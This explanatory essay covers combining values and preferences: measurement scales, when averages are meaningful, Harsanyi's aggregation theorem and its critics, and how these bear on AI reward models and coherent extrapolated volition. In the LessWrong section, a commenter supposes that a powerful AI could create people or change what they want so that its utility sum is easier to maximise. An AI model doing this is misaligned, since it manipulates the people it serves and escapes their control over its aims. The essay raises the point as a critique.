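# Can values be averaged? Combining the values of different people and theories into one representation

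## What it means to combine values, and when arithmetic on them is meaningful

Value aggregation is the combination of several sets of values or preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Elections do this with votes, and cost-benefit studies do it with sums of money. Aggregation is studied in social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy. The field's modern framework comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951, although Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet were already arguing about voting rules in eighteenth-century France. More recently, aggregation has also become an engineering problem, because companies train AI systems on the judgements of many people who disagree, and training gives each system a single way of behaving.

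The obvious way to combine people's values is to write each person's values as numbers and average them. Any numbers can be averaged, but the result is meaningful for ten people's weights and meaningless for their telephone numbers. Numbers that represent values fall somewhere between these two cases, and it takes some care to work out where.

### Four things that people combine

"Combining values" covers at least four tasks, and how well an average is justified depends on the task. It is easiest to justify when pooling evidence. Suppose three friends guess how much Ana would enjoy a holiday in Norway. They are all estimating the same quantity, and their errors may partly cancel, so the mean is a sensible estimate.

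Different people's preferences are not noisy readings of a single underlying quantity. If Ana wants to go to Norway and Ben hates the cold, averaging their attitudes might give "mildly in favour", which describes neither of them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe how the usual method of training language models on human feedback treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators hold opposed values, fitting one score to everybody's answers becomes a way of aggregating those values, and it settles the trade-offs between them while hiding how.

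A single person also has several values to combine, such as a short commute and interesting work. Because both values are hers, she can ask herself how many extra minutes on the train more interesting work would be worth, but nobody can answer that kind of question for Ana and Ben together.

Rival moral theories are a mixed case. Someone who cannot decide between utilitarianism and a theory of individual rights may treat the two as competing hypotheses, which looks like pooling evidence. But each theory ranks actions in its own terms, and one of them may supply no numbers, or numbers in a unit that has no meaning in the other. In that respect the theories are more like Ana and Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists moral uncertainty, one person's many criteria and the merging of evidence among the problems to which philosophers have applied Arrow's results.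 It rightly cautions that how much those results show depends, case by case, on whether Arrow's assumptions fit.

### Preferences, gambles and utility functions

A preference is a comparison between two options, such as Ana preferring X to Y. A preference ordering compares every pair of options without cycles, so if Ana prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. Suppose X, Y and Z are three plans for a budget that Ana and Ben share. Ana ranks X first, then Y, then Z, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order.

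Unanimity, which economists call the Pareto condition, is a requirement that is hard to object to. If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must place that option higher. This doesn't yet constrain the combined ranking for Ana and Ben, because they disagree about every pair.

Numbers come in through gambles. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of outcomes with a known chance for each. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about people whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. Completeness and transitivity are the two properties of an ordering just given. Continuity holds that if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The fourth condition, independence, carries most of the weight. Writing ≽ for "is at least as good as", it reads:

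L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every chance p above zero.

Under the independence axiom, if Ana prefers X to Y, she must also prefer a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y when the remaining 70 per cent brings Z in both gambles. Because the chance of Z is the same in both, it should not affect her choice. In laboratory experiments, many people do let it affect their choices, and several rival theories of choice drop or loosen the axiom. It still has many defenders as a standard for what a careful chooser would do.

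For anyone who meets all four conditions, the theorem guarantees a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that L ≽ M exactly when L's expected number is at least as high as M's. We can find these numbers by asking the person only about gambles. Suppose Ana is indifferent between getting Y for certain and tossing a fair coin between X and Z. Then Y lies halfway between X and Z for her, and we can represent this by assigning 10, 5 and 0 to X, Y and Z. Suppose Ben is indifferent between Y and a lottery that gives Z with a chance of 4/7 and X otherwise. We can represent this by assigning 0, 4 and 7 to X, Y and Z.

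But other numbers would record the same facts. If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by a positive constant a and add any constant b, every lottery's expected number changes from E to aE + b, so the lotteries stay in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* includes this in its statement of the theorem, where the utility function is unique "up to positive affine transformation", the technical term for multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant. No other kind of change preserves the order of all the lotteries. Squaring Ana's numbers, for example, gives 100, 25 and 0. Her ranking of the three plans stays the same, but the coin toss now has an expected value of 50 against 25 for Y, which contradicts her indifference.

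Including gambles also allows Ana and Ben to agree on something, even though they disagree about every pair of plans. A lottery with a 45 per cent chance of X, Ana's favourite, and a 55 per cent chance of Z, Ben's favourite, gives Ana an expected utility of 4.5, less than the 5 she gets from Y. It gives Ben 3.85, less than the 4 he gets from Y. Both therefore prefer Y to the lottery, and a combined ranking that covers gambles has to respect that shared preference.

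The utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem summarise which gambles a person would take. The theorem does not justify reading a utility of 10 as ten units of happiness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that they had practically defined utility as whatever people maximise the expected value of. A person's utility function may also include a great deal of concern for other people.

### Scales, and what a change of numbers may alter

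Psychologists faced the same difficulty before economists did. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. Its members met for years and never agreed. One argued that a quantitative law of sensation was meaningless "until a meaning can be given to the concept of addition" for sensations. A sceptic would now say something very similar about adding values.

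In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered the committee by shifting the question to what kind of scale a measurement uses. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, with different rules producing different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on its admissible transformations, which are the changes we can make to the numbers so that they still serve their purpose. The lowest kind is the nominal scale, where the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. The other three kinds matter for values, and Marichal (2009) gives everyday examples of each in *Aggregation functions for decision making*.

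| Scale | Admissible transformation | Example | What the numbers convey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | air quality graded from 1 to 5 | order only |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius to Fahrenheit | order, and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a > 0 | kilograms to pounds | all of that, and ratios of the numbers themselves |

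A city that grades its air from 1 to 5 could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23, because only the order of the grades matters. With temperatures, the size of the differences matters too. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 10 to 15, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 9 degrees each. But 10 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 5, since the same two temperatures are 50 and 41 in Fahrenheit.

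This gives a test for any claim made with numbers. In Marichal's wording of the standard definition, a statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same when we replace every scale with another acceptable version of itself. A statement that is meaningless in this sense can still be intelligible, but its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are measured on an interval scale, so it is meaningful to compare differences between them but not their ratios. If Ana's gain from moving from Z to Y equals her gain from moving from Y to X, she is indifferent between Y and a coin toss between X and Z. Her utilities for X, Y and Z could then be 10, 5 and 0, but adding 10 to each gives 20, 15 and 10, which represent the same preferences. X has twice the utility of Y only in the first set, so "X is worth twice as much to Ana as Y" is not meaningful.

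### When averages reverse

Several raters can share one ordinal scale, agreeing on what each grade means but not on how far apart the grades are. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, compare two pairs of ratings, (3, 5) and (1, 8). The first has a mean of 4 and the second a mean of 4.5. If the grades are relabeled so that 1 stays 1, 3 becomes 4, 5 becomes 7 and 8 stays 8, their order doesn't change, but the means become 5.5 and 4.5, so the first pair now has the higher mean.

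Comparisons based on an order statistic (the lowest rating, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest) cannot reverse like this, because whoever gave the third-lowest rating before an order-preserving relabelling still gives the third-lowest rating after it. Marichal and Mesiar set out theorems showing that a rule must be an order statistic if it treats all raters alike, returns the common grade when they all give the same one, never gives a lower result when a rating rises, and makes comparisons that are meaningful on a shared ordinal scale without fixed end points. With an odd number of raters, the median is the familiar example.

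Researchers still routinely average five-point ratings, and Stevens tolerated this. He thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them was strictly improper, but he saw "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for the practice in its often fruitful results. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. Whether his classification should govern the choice of statistics at all has remained in dispute, as Narens and Mausfeld (1992) note, but the reversal is a matter of arithmetic and holds either way. A rule for deciding between people's values also has less room for convenient approximation than an opinion survey does.

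If the raters do not even share the grades, so that one person's "good" may be another's "fair", the median goes too. Marichal and Mesiar report that with a separate ordinal scale for each person, a meaningful rule that returns the common grade when all the grades coincide can only copy one fixed person's rating. It is not hard to see why. Suppose one rater puts option A higher and another puts option B higher. By stretching each rater's scale separately, one can turn this clash into any other clash of the same form, mild or violent. A rule that may not depend on the stretching has to resolve all of them the same way, and so it always sides with the same rater. (It could also call every clash a tie, but then it ends up ignoring both people altogether.)

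Even when people score on ratio scales, the ranking by arithmetic mean can depend on the unit each person uses. Suppose two members of a panel score two projects for importance, each on her own ratio scale, where zero means no importance. The first member gives project A a 6 and project B a 2. The second gives A a 1 and B a 4. The means are 3.5 for A and 3 for B, so A ranks higher. If the second member had used a unit a tenth the size, her scores would have been 10 and 40, and the means would have been 8 for A and 21 for B. B would then rank higher, even though her opinion was the same.

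The geometric mean, which here is the square root of the product of the two scores, ranks the projects the same way in either set of units. It is about 2.4 for A and 2.8 for B with the original units, and about 7.7 and 8.9 with the new ones. B leads by the same proportion both times because changing one rater's unit multiplies every project's geometric mean by the same factor. More generally, Marichal and Mesiar cite a proof that when the inputs are independent ratio scales and the output is a ratio scale, the only continuous rules are products of powers of the inputs, times a constant, which excludes sums.

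A geometric mean of utilities is meaningful only if the utilities have a true zero, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish one. With the numbers given above, plan Y has the highest geometric mean for Ana and Ben. If we add 10 to each of Ben's numbers, they still represent the same preferences, but plan X now has the highest geometric mean.

There is a good case for the arithmetic mean when the values being combined share a common interval scale. Marichal shows that only the minimum, the maximum and the arithmetic mean satisfy four conditions. The rule must treat everyone alike, never fall when an input rises, and respect a shared unit and zero. It must also give the same answer for a square table of scores whether the rows or the columns are combined first. The problem with averaging is that it assumes the inputs share such a scale.

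### What happens to Ana and Ben

Adding Ana's 10, 5 and 0 to Ben's 0, 4 and 7 gives 10 for X, 9 for Y and 7 for Z, so X ranks first. Doubling Ben's numbers to 0, 8 and 14 changes none of his choices, and he is still indifferent between Y and a 4/7 chance of Z. But the sums become 10, 13 and 14, so Z now ranks first.

| | X | Y | Z | Highest sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 0 | |
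| Ben | 0 | 4 | 7 | |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 7 | X |
| Sum with Ben's numbers times 1.5 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | Y |
| Sum with Ben's numbers doubled | 10 | 13 | 14 | Z |

Any of the three plans can win, depending on the number k by which we multiply Ben's utilities. X has the highest sum when k is below 1.25, Y when k is between 1.25 and 5/3, and Z when k is above 5/3. Ana's and Ben's preferences are the same for every k, so the choice of k determines which plan wins.

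Adding 100 to all of Ben's numbers, by contrast, adds 100 to every total and doesn't change the winner. So a sum needs a common unit but not a common zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the cases this way. If each person's numbers may undergo their own "scaling and shifting", neither comparisons between people nor the sum has any meaning. If everyone's numbers must be scaled by the same factor, though each person's may still shift separately, then it makes sense to ask whether Ana gains more from X than Ben loses, and the utilitarian sum is available. Ana's and Ben's choices among gambles put them in the first case, which provides less information. Any way of supplying the missing unit, such as giving everyone's best option the same number and everyone's worst option zero, is a further premise that needs defending.

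### Numbers inside AI systems

In machine learning, a principal is a person or group whose values an AI system is supposed to serve. A reward function assigns numbers to situations, actions or answers, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that makes those numbers large. Unlike a utility function, which describes what somebody prefers, a reward function is a tool for shaping a system and may not describe anyone's preferences very well.

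Developers usually train a language model's reward function on people's choices rather than write it by hand. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a network called a reward model to score answers so that the scores predict the choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the chance is one half, and if y scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent.

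Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly optimal.

Bradley–Terry scores don't fit neatly into the table of scales. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, but doubling the scores raises the predicted 73 per cent to 88. The formula therefore fixes a unit, but that unit reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may not match how much they care. With many annotators, each score describes the whole group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that this kind of reward learning can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests against each other that nobody openly adopted.

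There are four competing views on what to do about the missing unit. The first is that a common unit exists or people can reasonably adopt one, so values can be combined as a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi derived this form from unanimity and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The second is that values should be combined through bargaining, by looking for the compromise people would accept when each of them measures gains from what would happen without an agreement. This removes the need for a common unit. The third is that only the order of each person's options is reliable enough to use, so combining values has to work like voting. The fourth is that values share no single scale, even within one person, so a faithful combination will sometimes leave two options unranked or keep several separate measures.

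## The view that values add as weighted sums

The oldest proposal for combining people's values is to add them up. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who made utilitarianism widely known, said to "sum up the numbers" for everyone an act affects and "take the balance". Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never explained why the numbers should be summed rather than combined another way, and that John Stuart Mill hardly made the claim explicit. Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955. He started from choices among gambles, assumed nothing about pleasure or welfare, and derived the sum from unanimity.

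### Harsanyi's theorem

Picture a fixed set of people and a set of lotteries over outcomes that affect them all, with chances that everyone accepts. (When people disagree about the chances, the theorem fails.) "The group" will mean whoever ranks these lotteries on everyone's behalf, which might be a committee, an official or an AI system. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among the lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
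- The group's preferences meet them too.
- Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well.

Now choose any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ for the people and W for the group. In the version that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, there are fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

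W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant b makes no difference to the ranking, and the a's are the weights. These three assumptions alone allow negative weights. We can choose weights that are all positive if the group also follows a stronger form of unanimity, preferring L to M whenever somebody prefers L and nobody prefers M.

Harsanyi called his assumptions "almost trivial". In *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) agree that these are everyday assumptions in economics, but think Harsanyi put them to controversial use.

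### Why the sum follows

The core of the proof is that W depends only on the expected utility a lottery gives each person. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too, and W is the same for both. We can therefore write W as a function F of the individual utilities. Anything else about a lottery, such as how equally it treats people, can affect the group's ranking only through someone's utility.

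Next, mix two lotteries, taking the first with chance p and the second otherwise. Each person's expected utility for the mixture is the matching average of that person's utilities for the two lotteries. The same goes for W, because the group meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions as well. If u and v are the two lists, then

F(pu + (1 − p)v) = pF(u) + (1 − p)F(v).

A function with this property has a flat graph, like a tilted plane, so it equals a constant plus the sum of the entries in the list, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

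Ana and Ben's shared budget is an example. Their utilities were (10, 0) for plan X, (5, 4) for Y and (0, 7) for Z, with Ana's number first. Suppose a fourth plan, V, gives them (5, 3.5). A fair coin toss between X and Z also gives Ana 5 and Ben 3.5 in expectation, so each of them is indifferent between V and the toss. The group has to be indifferent too, which puts V halfway between X and Z on the group's scale. The group therefore can't prefer V to the toss on the ground that V leaves nobody with zero.

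Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the weighted sum from an example in which two people, here called Ana and Ben, receive fruit. The example makes it easier to see where the weights come from. Both people like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's scale assigns 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. An apple has a value of 0.6 for Ana, which means that she is indifferent between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. A strawberry has a value of 0.8 for Ben. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The problem is where to place the outcome in which Ana gets an apple and Ben gets a strawberry.

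In one coin toss, heads gives Ana the apple and Ben the strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In another, heads gives Ana the apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben the strawberry. Each person has the same half chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so both are indifferent between them, and the group must be too. Since two coconuts count as zero, the apple and the strawberry together must be worth the sum of what each is worth alone to the group.

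Suppose the group values "banana for Ana, coconut for Ben" at 0.4. Ana values an apple as much as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and Ben gets a coconut either way, so her apple adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the group's value. "Banana for Ben, coconut for Ana" must be worth 0.6, because the two values have to add up to 1, the value of a banana for each of them. Ben's strawberry then adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, for a total of 0.72.

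Ana's weight, 0.4, is the value the group places on giving her the best outcome on her scale while Ben gets the worst on his. Ana's and Ben's preferences don't determine that number. The coin-toss argument also assumes that we can pair any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof relied on this assumption for decades before he stated it. Other proofs don't require it.

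### What the theorem decides for Ana and Ben

If Ana's utility in the budget example has weight w and Ben's has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w for X, 4 + w for Y and 7 − 7w for Z. Y beats X when w is below 4/9 and beats Z when w is above 3/8, so Y has the highest sum only if Ana's weight is between 0.375 and about 0.444.

| Ana's weight | X | Y | Z | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
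| 0.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 | Z |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | Y |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | X |

Each plan can win under some weights, but the theorem still restricts the group's ranking. No positive weights put Y last, because that would require w to be both above 0.444 and below 0.375. This rules out two of the six possible group rankings, even though Ana and Ben disagree about every pair of plans. The one thing they agree on is that Y is better than a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of X and a 55 per cent chance of Z. If the group ranked Y below both X and Z, the independence axiom would make it rank Y below every lottery between them, including this one, which would override both people.

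The theorem does not supply the weights, and a weight means little without the scale it multiplies. If the weights sum to 1 and we double Ben's numbers, Ana's weight must rise from 0.4 to about 0.57 to keep the group ranking the same.

Sometimes the weights are not unique even when the utility scales are fixed. Suppose a third person, Cara, has a utility function equal to Ana's plus Ben's. If the group adds up all three with weights of 1, the total is twice Ana's utility plus twice Ben's. Weights of 3 for Ana, 3 for Ben and −1 for Cara give the same total. Fleurbaey and Mongin use a case much like this to show that some weights can be negative even when the group follows the stronger form of unanimity. The weights are unique only when nobody's utility function is a constant plus a weighted sum of other people's.

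In 1955, Harsanyi recognized that different observers could weight people's utilities differently. He later proposed choosing the utility functions so that the weights are equal. This is always possible, because we can rescale each utility function to absorb its weight, so it doesn't settle how much each person should count. Mongin and Pivato regret that he gave up his earlier view.

Equal weights follow more respectably if we can compare how well off different people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome stays exactly as good when people trade places in how well off they are. Swapping Ana's level s with Ben's level t must then leave the sum unchanged, so

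U_Ana(s) + U_Ben(t) = U_Ana(t) + U_Ben(s).

If we hold s fixed and rearrange, Ben's utility at any level t equals Ana's utility at that level plus a constant, so the two scales share a unit. But the principle presupposes facts about when Ana and Ben are equally well off, and their choices among gambles do not establish those facts. People have proposed other methods for establishing them. Harsanyi held that anyone who meets his conditions must act as if they made comparisons between people's well-being, even when they have too little evidence to make them objectively.

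### A chooser who might turn out to be anyone

Harsanyi had a separate argument, first sketched in 1953, that seems to deliver equal weights directly. Imagine a chooser who has to rank the options without knowing which member of society he will be, with an equal chance of being each. In Harsanyi's mature version the chooser takes on that person's preferences as well as that person's circumstances. If the chooser meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and if he agrees with Ana about Ana's options whenever he imagines being Ana, then he ranks lotteries by

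W(p) = (1/n)(U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(p)).

This is an ordinary average. A chooser with a 50% chance of being Ana and a 50% chance of being Ben gets an expected value of 5 from X, 4.5 from Y and 3.5 from Z, and so picks X.

But if we double Ben's numbers, the chooser's expectations become 5, 6.5 and 7, and he picks Z. He can't work out how being Ben under plan Z compares with being Ana under plan X just from having an equal chance of being each person. He has to place both on one scale of his own, and doing so fixes the exchange rate between Ana and Ben. Mongin and Pivato make the general point that the 1/n in the formula is meaningless unless we restrict the utility functions in some way, because we could use any other weights and rescale those functions to match.

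The thought experiment also has problems. A person who sets aside his taste for luxuries may well judge more fairly, but if he sets aside all of his preferences, it is unclear who is left to judge. Mongin and Pivato also doubt that anyone can empathize with others fully enough. A present-day Alice can take on some of the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all, and perhaps not the same ones for each. The choice also depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. The philosopher John Rawls argued that someone who knew nothing of his place in society should not use probabilities at all and should pick the arrangement whose worst position is best. If Ana's and Ben's utilities were comparable as they stand, that would be plan Y, where the lower utility is 4, compared with 0 in X and Z.

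Harsanyi thought that the equal-chance argument revealed more about the nature of morality than his theorem did, but he granted that the theorem rests on much weaker assumptions. The theorem is the better foundation for a rule that combines values, while the equal-chance argument is more useful as a reminder of the kind of judgement that goes into setting a weight.

### Fair lotteries

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should draw lots. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this form against Harsanyi. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 for the patient who gets the kidney and 0 for the other, and both patients have equal weight. The total is then 1 whether the hospital gives the kidney directly to the first patient or holds a fair draw, no matter who wins. The two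 options therefore score the same, even though the draw gives the second patient what Diamond called a "fair shake".

Adjusting the weights won't resolve the conflict. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) trace it to a condition they call State Dominance, under which two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. Expected utility theory implies this condition, so if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, a lottery between them cannot be better than giving it directly to one of them. Diamond concluded that the group should not have to meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, even if each person does.

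Harsanyi replied that officials should not be exempt from ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that Harsanyi was taking for granted what those standards are, when Diamond's case puts that in doubt. Harsanyi also argued that the patients have already been through a "great lottery of life", which decided who would be born as whom, so a further draw adds no fairness. This argument works only if we treat an imagined lottery over identities as equivalent to a real one over kidneys, which a patient who never gets a chance at the kidney has little reason to accept.

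A better reply, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, is to describe the outcomes more fully. "The first patient gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "the first patient gets it because the hospital picked her". If the second patient suffers a wrong worth 0.1 when nobody holds a draw, the total is 1 for the draw and 0.9 for the direct gift, so the sum favours the draw. This is partly right, because people do mind how they lose. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every lottery we can build from the outcomes, including one that gives "the first patient wins a fair draw" with certainty, and it is hard to say what that would be. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but they don't think this settles how to redescribe them, or whether this can be done without contradiction.

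Bradley and Stefánsson attribute the value of the draw to the patients' own attitudes to chance. If the kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance of it is worth more than half that, say 0.6, then the draw is worth 1.2 in total and a direct gift only 1. We can still add the values of people's prospects, but these people no longer meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so Harsanyi's theorem no longer justifies adding them. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory support the draw only under rather contrived assumptions. They favour their own theory, in which chances are among the things people care about.

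Egalitarians cannot easily avoid this problem. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which a coin toss decides what A and B get.

| | A, if heads | B, if heads | A, if tails | B, if tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option m | 9 | 81 | 81 | 9 |
| Option m′ | 25 | 64 | 64 | 25 |

Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might add the square roots of the utilities, which makes gains to the worse-off person count for more. Then m′ is better than m, because however the coin lands, m scores 3 + 9 = 12 and m′ scores 5 + 8 = 13. But A and B each expect 45 from m and only 44.5 from m′, so both prefer m. A group that corrects for inequality after the coin has landed will sometimes impose an option that every member would have voted against before the toss. A group that looks at how equal people's chances are, as Diamond wanted, avoids this but gives up State Dominance.

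### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities only summarise choices among gambles. Sen objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that social welfare might be the sum of. The economist John Weymark later made the objection more precise by pointing out that other numbers, such as the cubes of the utilities, could represent the same preferences. If we used those numbers, a plain sum of them would no longer give the group's ranking.

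Ana is indifferent between Y and a coin toss between X and Z. Y may be halfway between Z and X in how good it is for her. Or it may be only a quarter of the way up, and she accepts it because she is cautious and will give up a lot of welfare on average to avoid the risk of Z. Her choices would be the same in either case. In the second case, her welfare would be 100, 25 and 0 for X, Y and Z. These numbers are the squares of her utilities, so they misrepresent her choices among gambles, but they might still be the right measure of how well she fares.

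Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how much this matters by supposing that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but the sum of utilities is higher when well-being is equal. Ranking outcomes by this sum is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with either view. It leads to utilitarianism if people should be risk-neutral about their own well-being, and to prioritarianism if they should be cautious. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Sen was right to say that the theorem supports utilitarianism only with the further premise that utility rises linearly with well-being.

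Harsanyi never really engaged with the objection. He called Sen's distinction a "cumbersome camouflage operation", a refusal to use the word "welfare" for the number that represents a person's interests in every calculation. Greaves thinks he had a stronger case than he expressed. In her view, words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity before decision theory. People could tell which of two lives was going better, but there was no settled fact about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi could legitimately use gambles to make the word precise, and there was no other exact quantity he had failed to measure.

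Fleurbaey and Mongin grant Sen an independent measure of welfare. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and suppose that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respecting unanimous indifference. They prove that, if the possible outcomes are varied enough, the independent welfare numbers must themselves be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

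Suppose two cautious people each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. One option gives each of them a welfare of 4 for certain. The other is a coin toss that gives the winner 9 and the loser 0. Each person expects a utility of 2 from the certain option and 1.5 from the toss, so both prefer the certain option. But total welfare is 8 under the certain option and 9 under the toss, however the coin lands. A utilitarian who adds welfare must therefore prefer the toss and overrule them both.

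Someone who agrees with Sen can keep a separate measure of welfare and add it up, but must give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. The objection matters less for the narrower task of combining people's preferences, because nobody has to call the numbers welfare to add them. But a system that maximises such a sum may not maximise how well people's lives go.

The economist Marcus Fleming published another argument for addition in 1952, which doesn't use gambles, and Harsanyi adopted it. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only for two people, the ranking of those outcomes doesn't depend on how everyone else is faring. With at least three people and some technical conditions, we can take a small benefit to Ana as a unit, mark off steps of equal moral value on everyone else's scale, and compare outcomes by adding up the steps. This still leaves open how much welfare each step represents.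 A person who cares about relative position can also reject the premise, since whether Ben should have more may depend on what his neighbours have.

### A powerful AI in the role of the group

In the early 2010s, the theorem entered a debate on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, over coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that such an AI would have to maximise a weighted sum of people's utility functions. If it did anything else while still meeting the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, it could make a choice that is worse for everyone. The post also argues that people's utilities already reflect their caution about risk, and that adding a term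 for equality risks overruling everyone, as in the example of m and m′.

This is a strong argument against adding such terms casually, but readers of the post quickly found its limits. One objected that the right response to somebody who dislikes a theorem's conclusion is "tell me which of my premises you dislike". The theorem assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, but a powerful AI could create people, or change what they want, in ways that make its sum easier to maximise. The author added a note conceding the point. Other readers observed that humans do not meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Defenders answered that the AI would first work out what people's preferences would be if they did, but this moves much of the difficulty into that earlier step.

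The discussion also covered "utility monsters", beings who gain so much from resources that maximizing the sum of utilities would mean giving them everything. One reply was to multiply the monster's utility function by a small positive number, which the theorem allows. But choosing that number means deciding how much the monster's interests matter, and it is hard to see what could guide the choice except a prior view about how much the monster ought to get.

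### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose Ana and Ben have three new options. One gives Ana 10 and Ben nothing, one gives Ben 10 and Ana nothing, and the third, a compromise, gives each of them 4. With weight w on Ana, the three sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two is always 5 or more, so the compromise never has the highest sum. Many people would readily choose the compromise, so it looks like a serious defect that no weighted sum can rank it first.

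The reply is that a fair coin toss between the extremes gives each person 5 in expectation. Ana and Ben both prefer the toss to the compromise, so they could both do better than the compromise. If the compromise gave each of them 6, no toss between the extremes could be better for both, and the compromise would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, for any option in a finite set, there are weights, none negative and not all zero, that give it the highest weighted sum, possibly tied, unless everyone prefers some lottery among the other options to it.

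A group that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions has to rank the coin toss even if nobody would settle the question that way. Unanimity requires the group to prefer the toss to the compromise. Independence then requires it to prefer at least one of the extremes, where one person gets everything, to the compromise. Ana and Ben agreed only that the toss is better than the compromise. The conclusion that an extreme is also better depends on applying independence to the group, which is the assumption that Diamond rejected.

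A commenter on the LessWrong post gave a harder case. One agent wants 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants 90 per cent turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and each has a 30 per cent chance of winning if they fight. To leave neither agent worse off than if they fought, an AI would have to prefer a 50–50 lottery between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. No weighted sum can do that, because the lottery ties with both outcomes if the weights are equal and ranks below one of them if the weights are unequal.

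Another commenter suggested tossing the coin before building the AI and using the result to set its weights. Before the toss, each agent has an expected utility of 0.5, and the finished AI maximises an ordinary weighted sum. The person who had raised the problem agreed that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the agents have already chosen the lottery themselves and the AI then serves whoever won the toss. Both agents accepted the lottery because each could have had 30 per cent by fighting, and the weighted sum doesn't include that figure.

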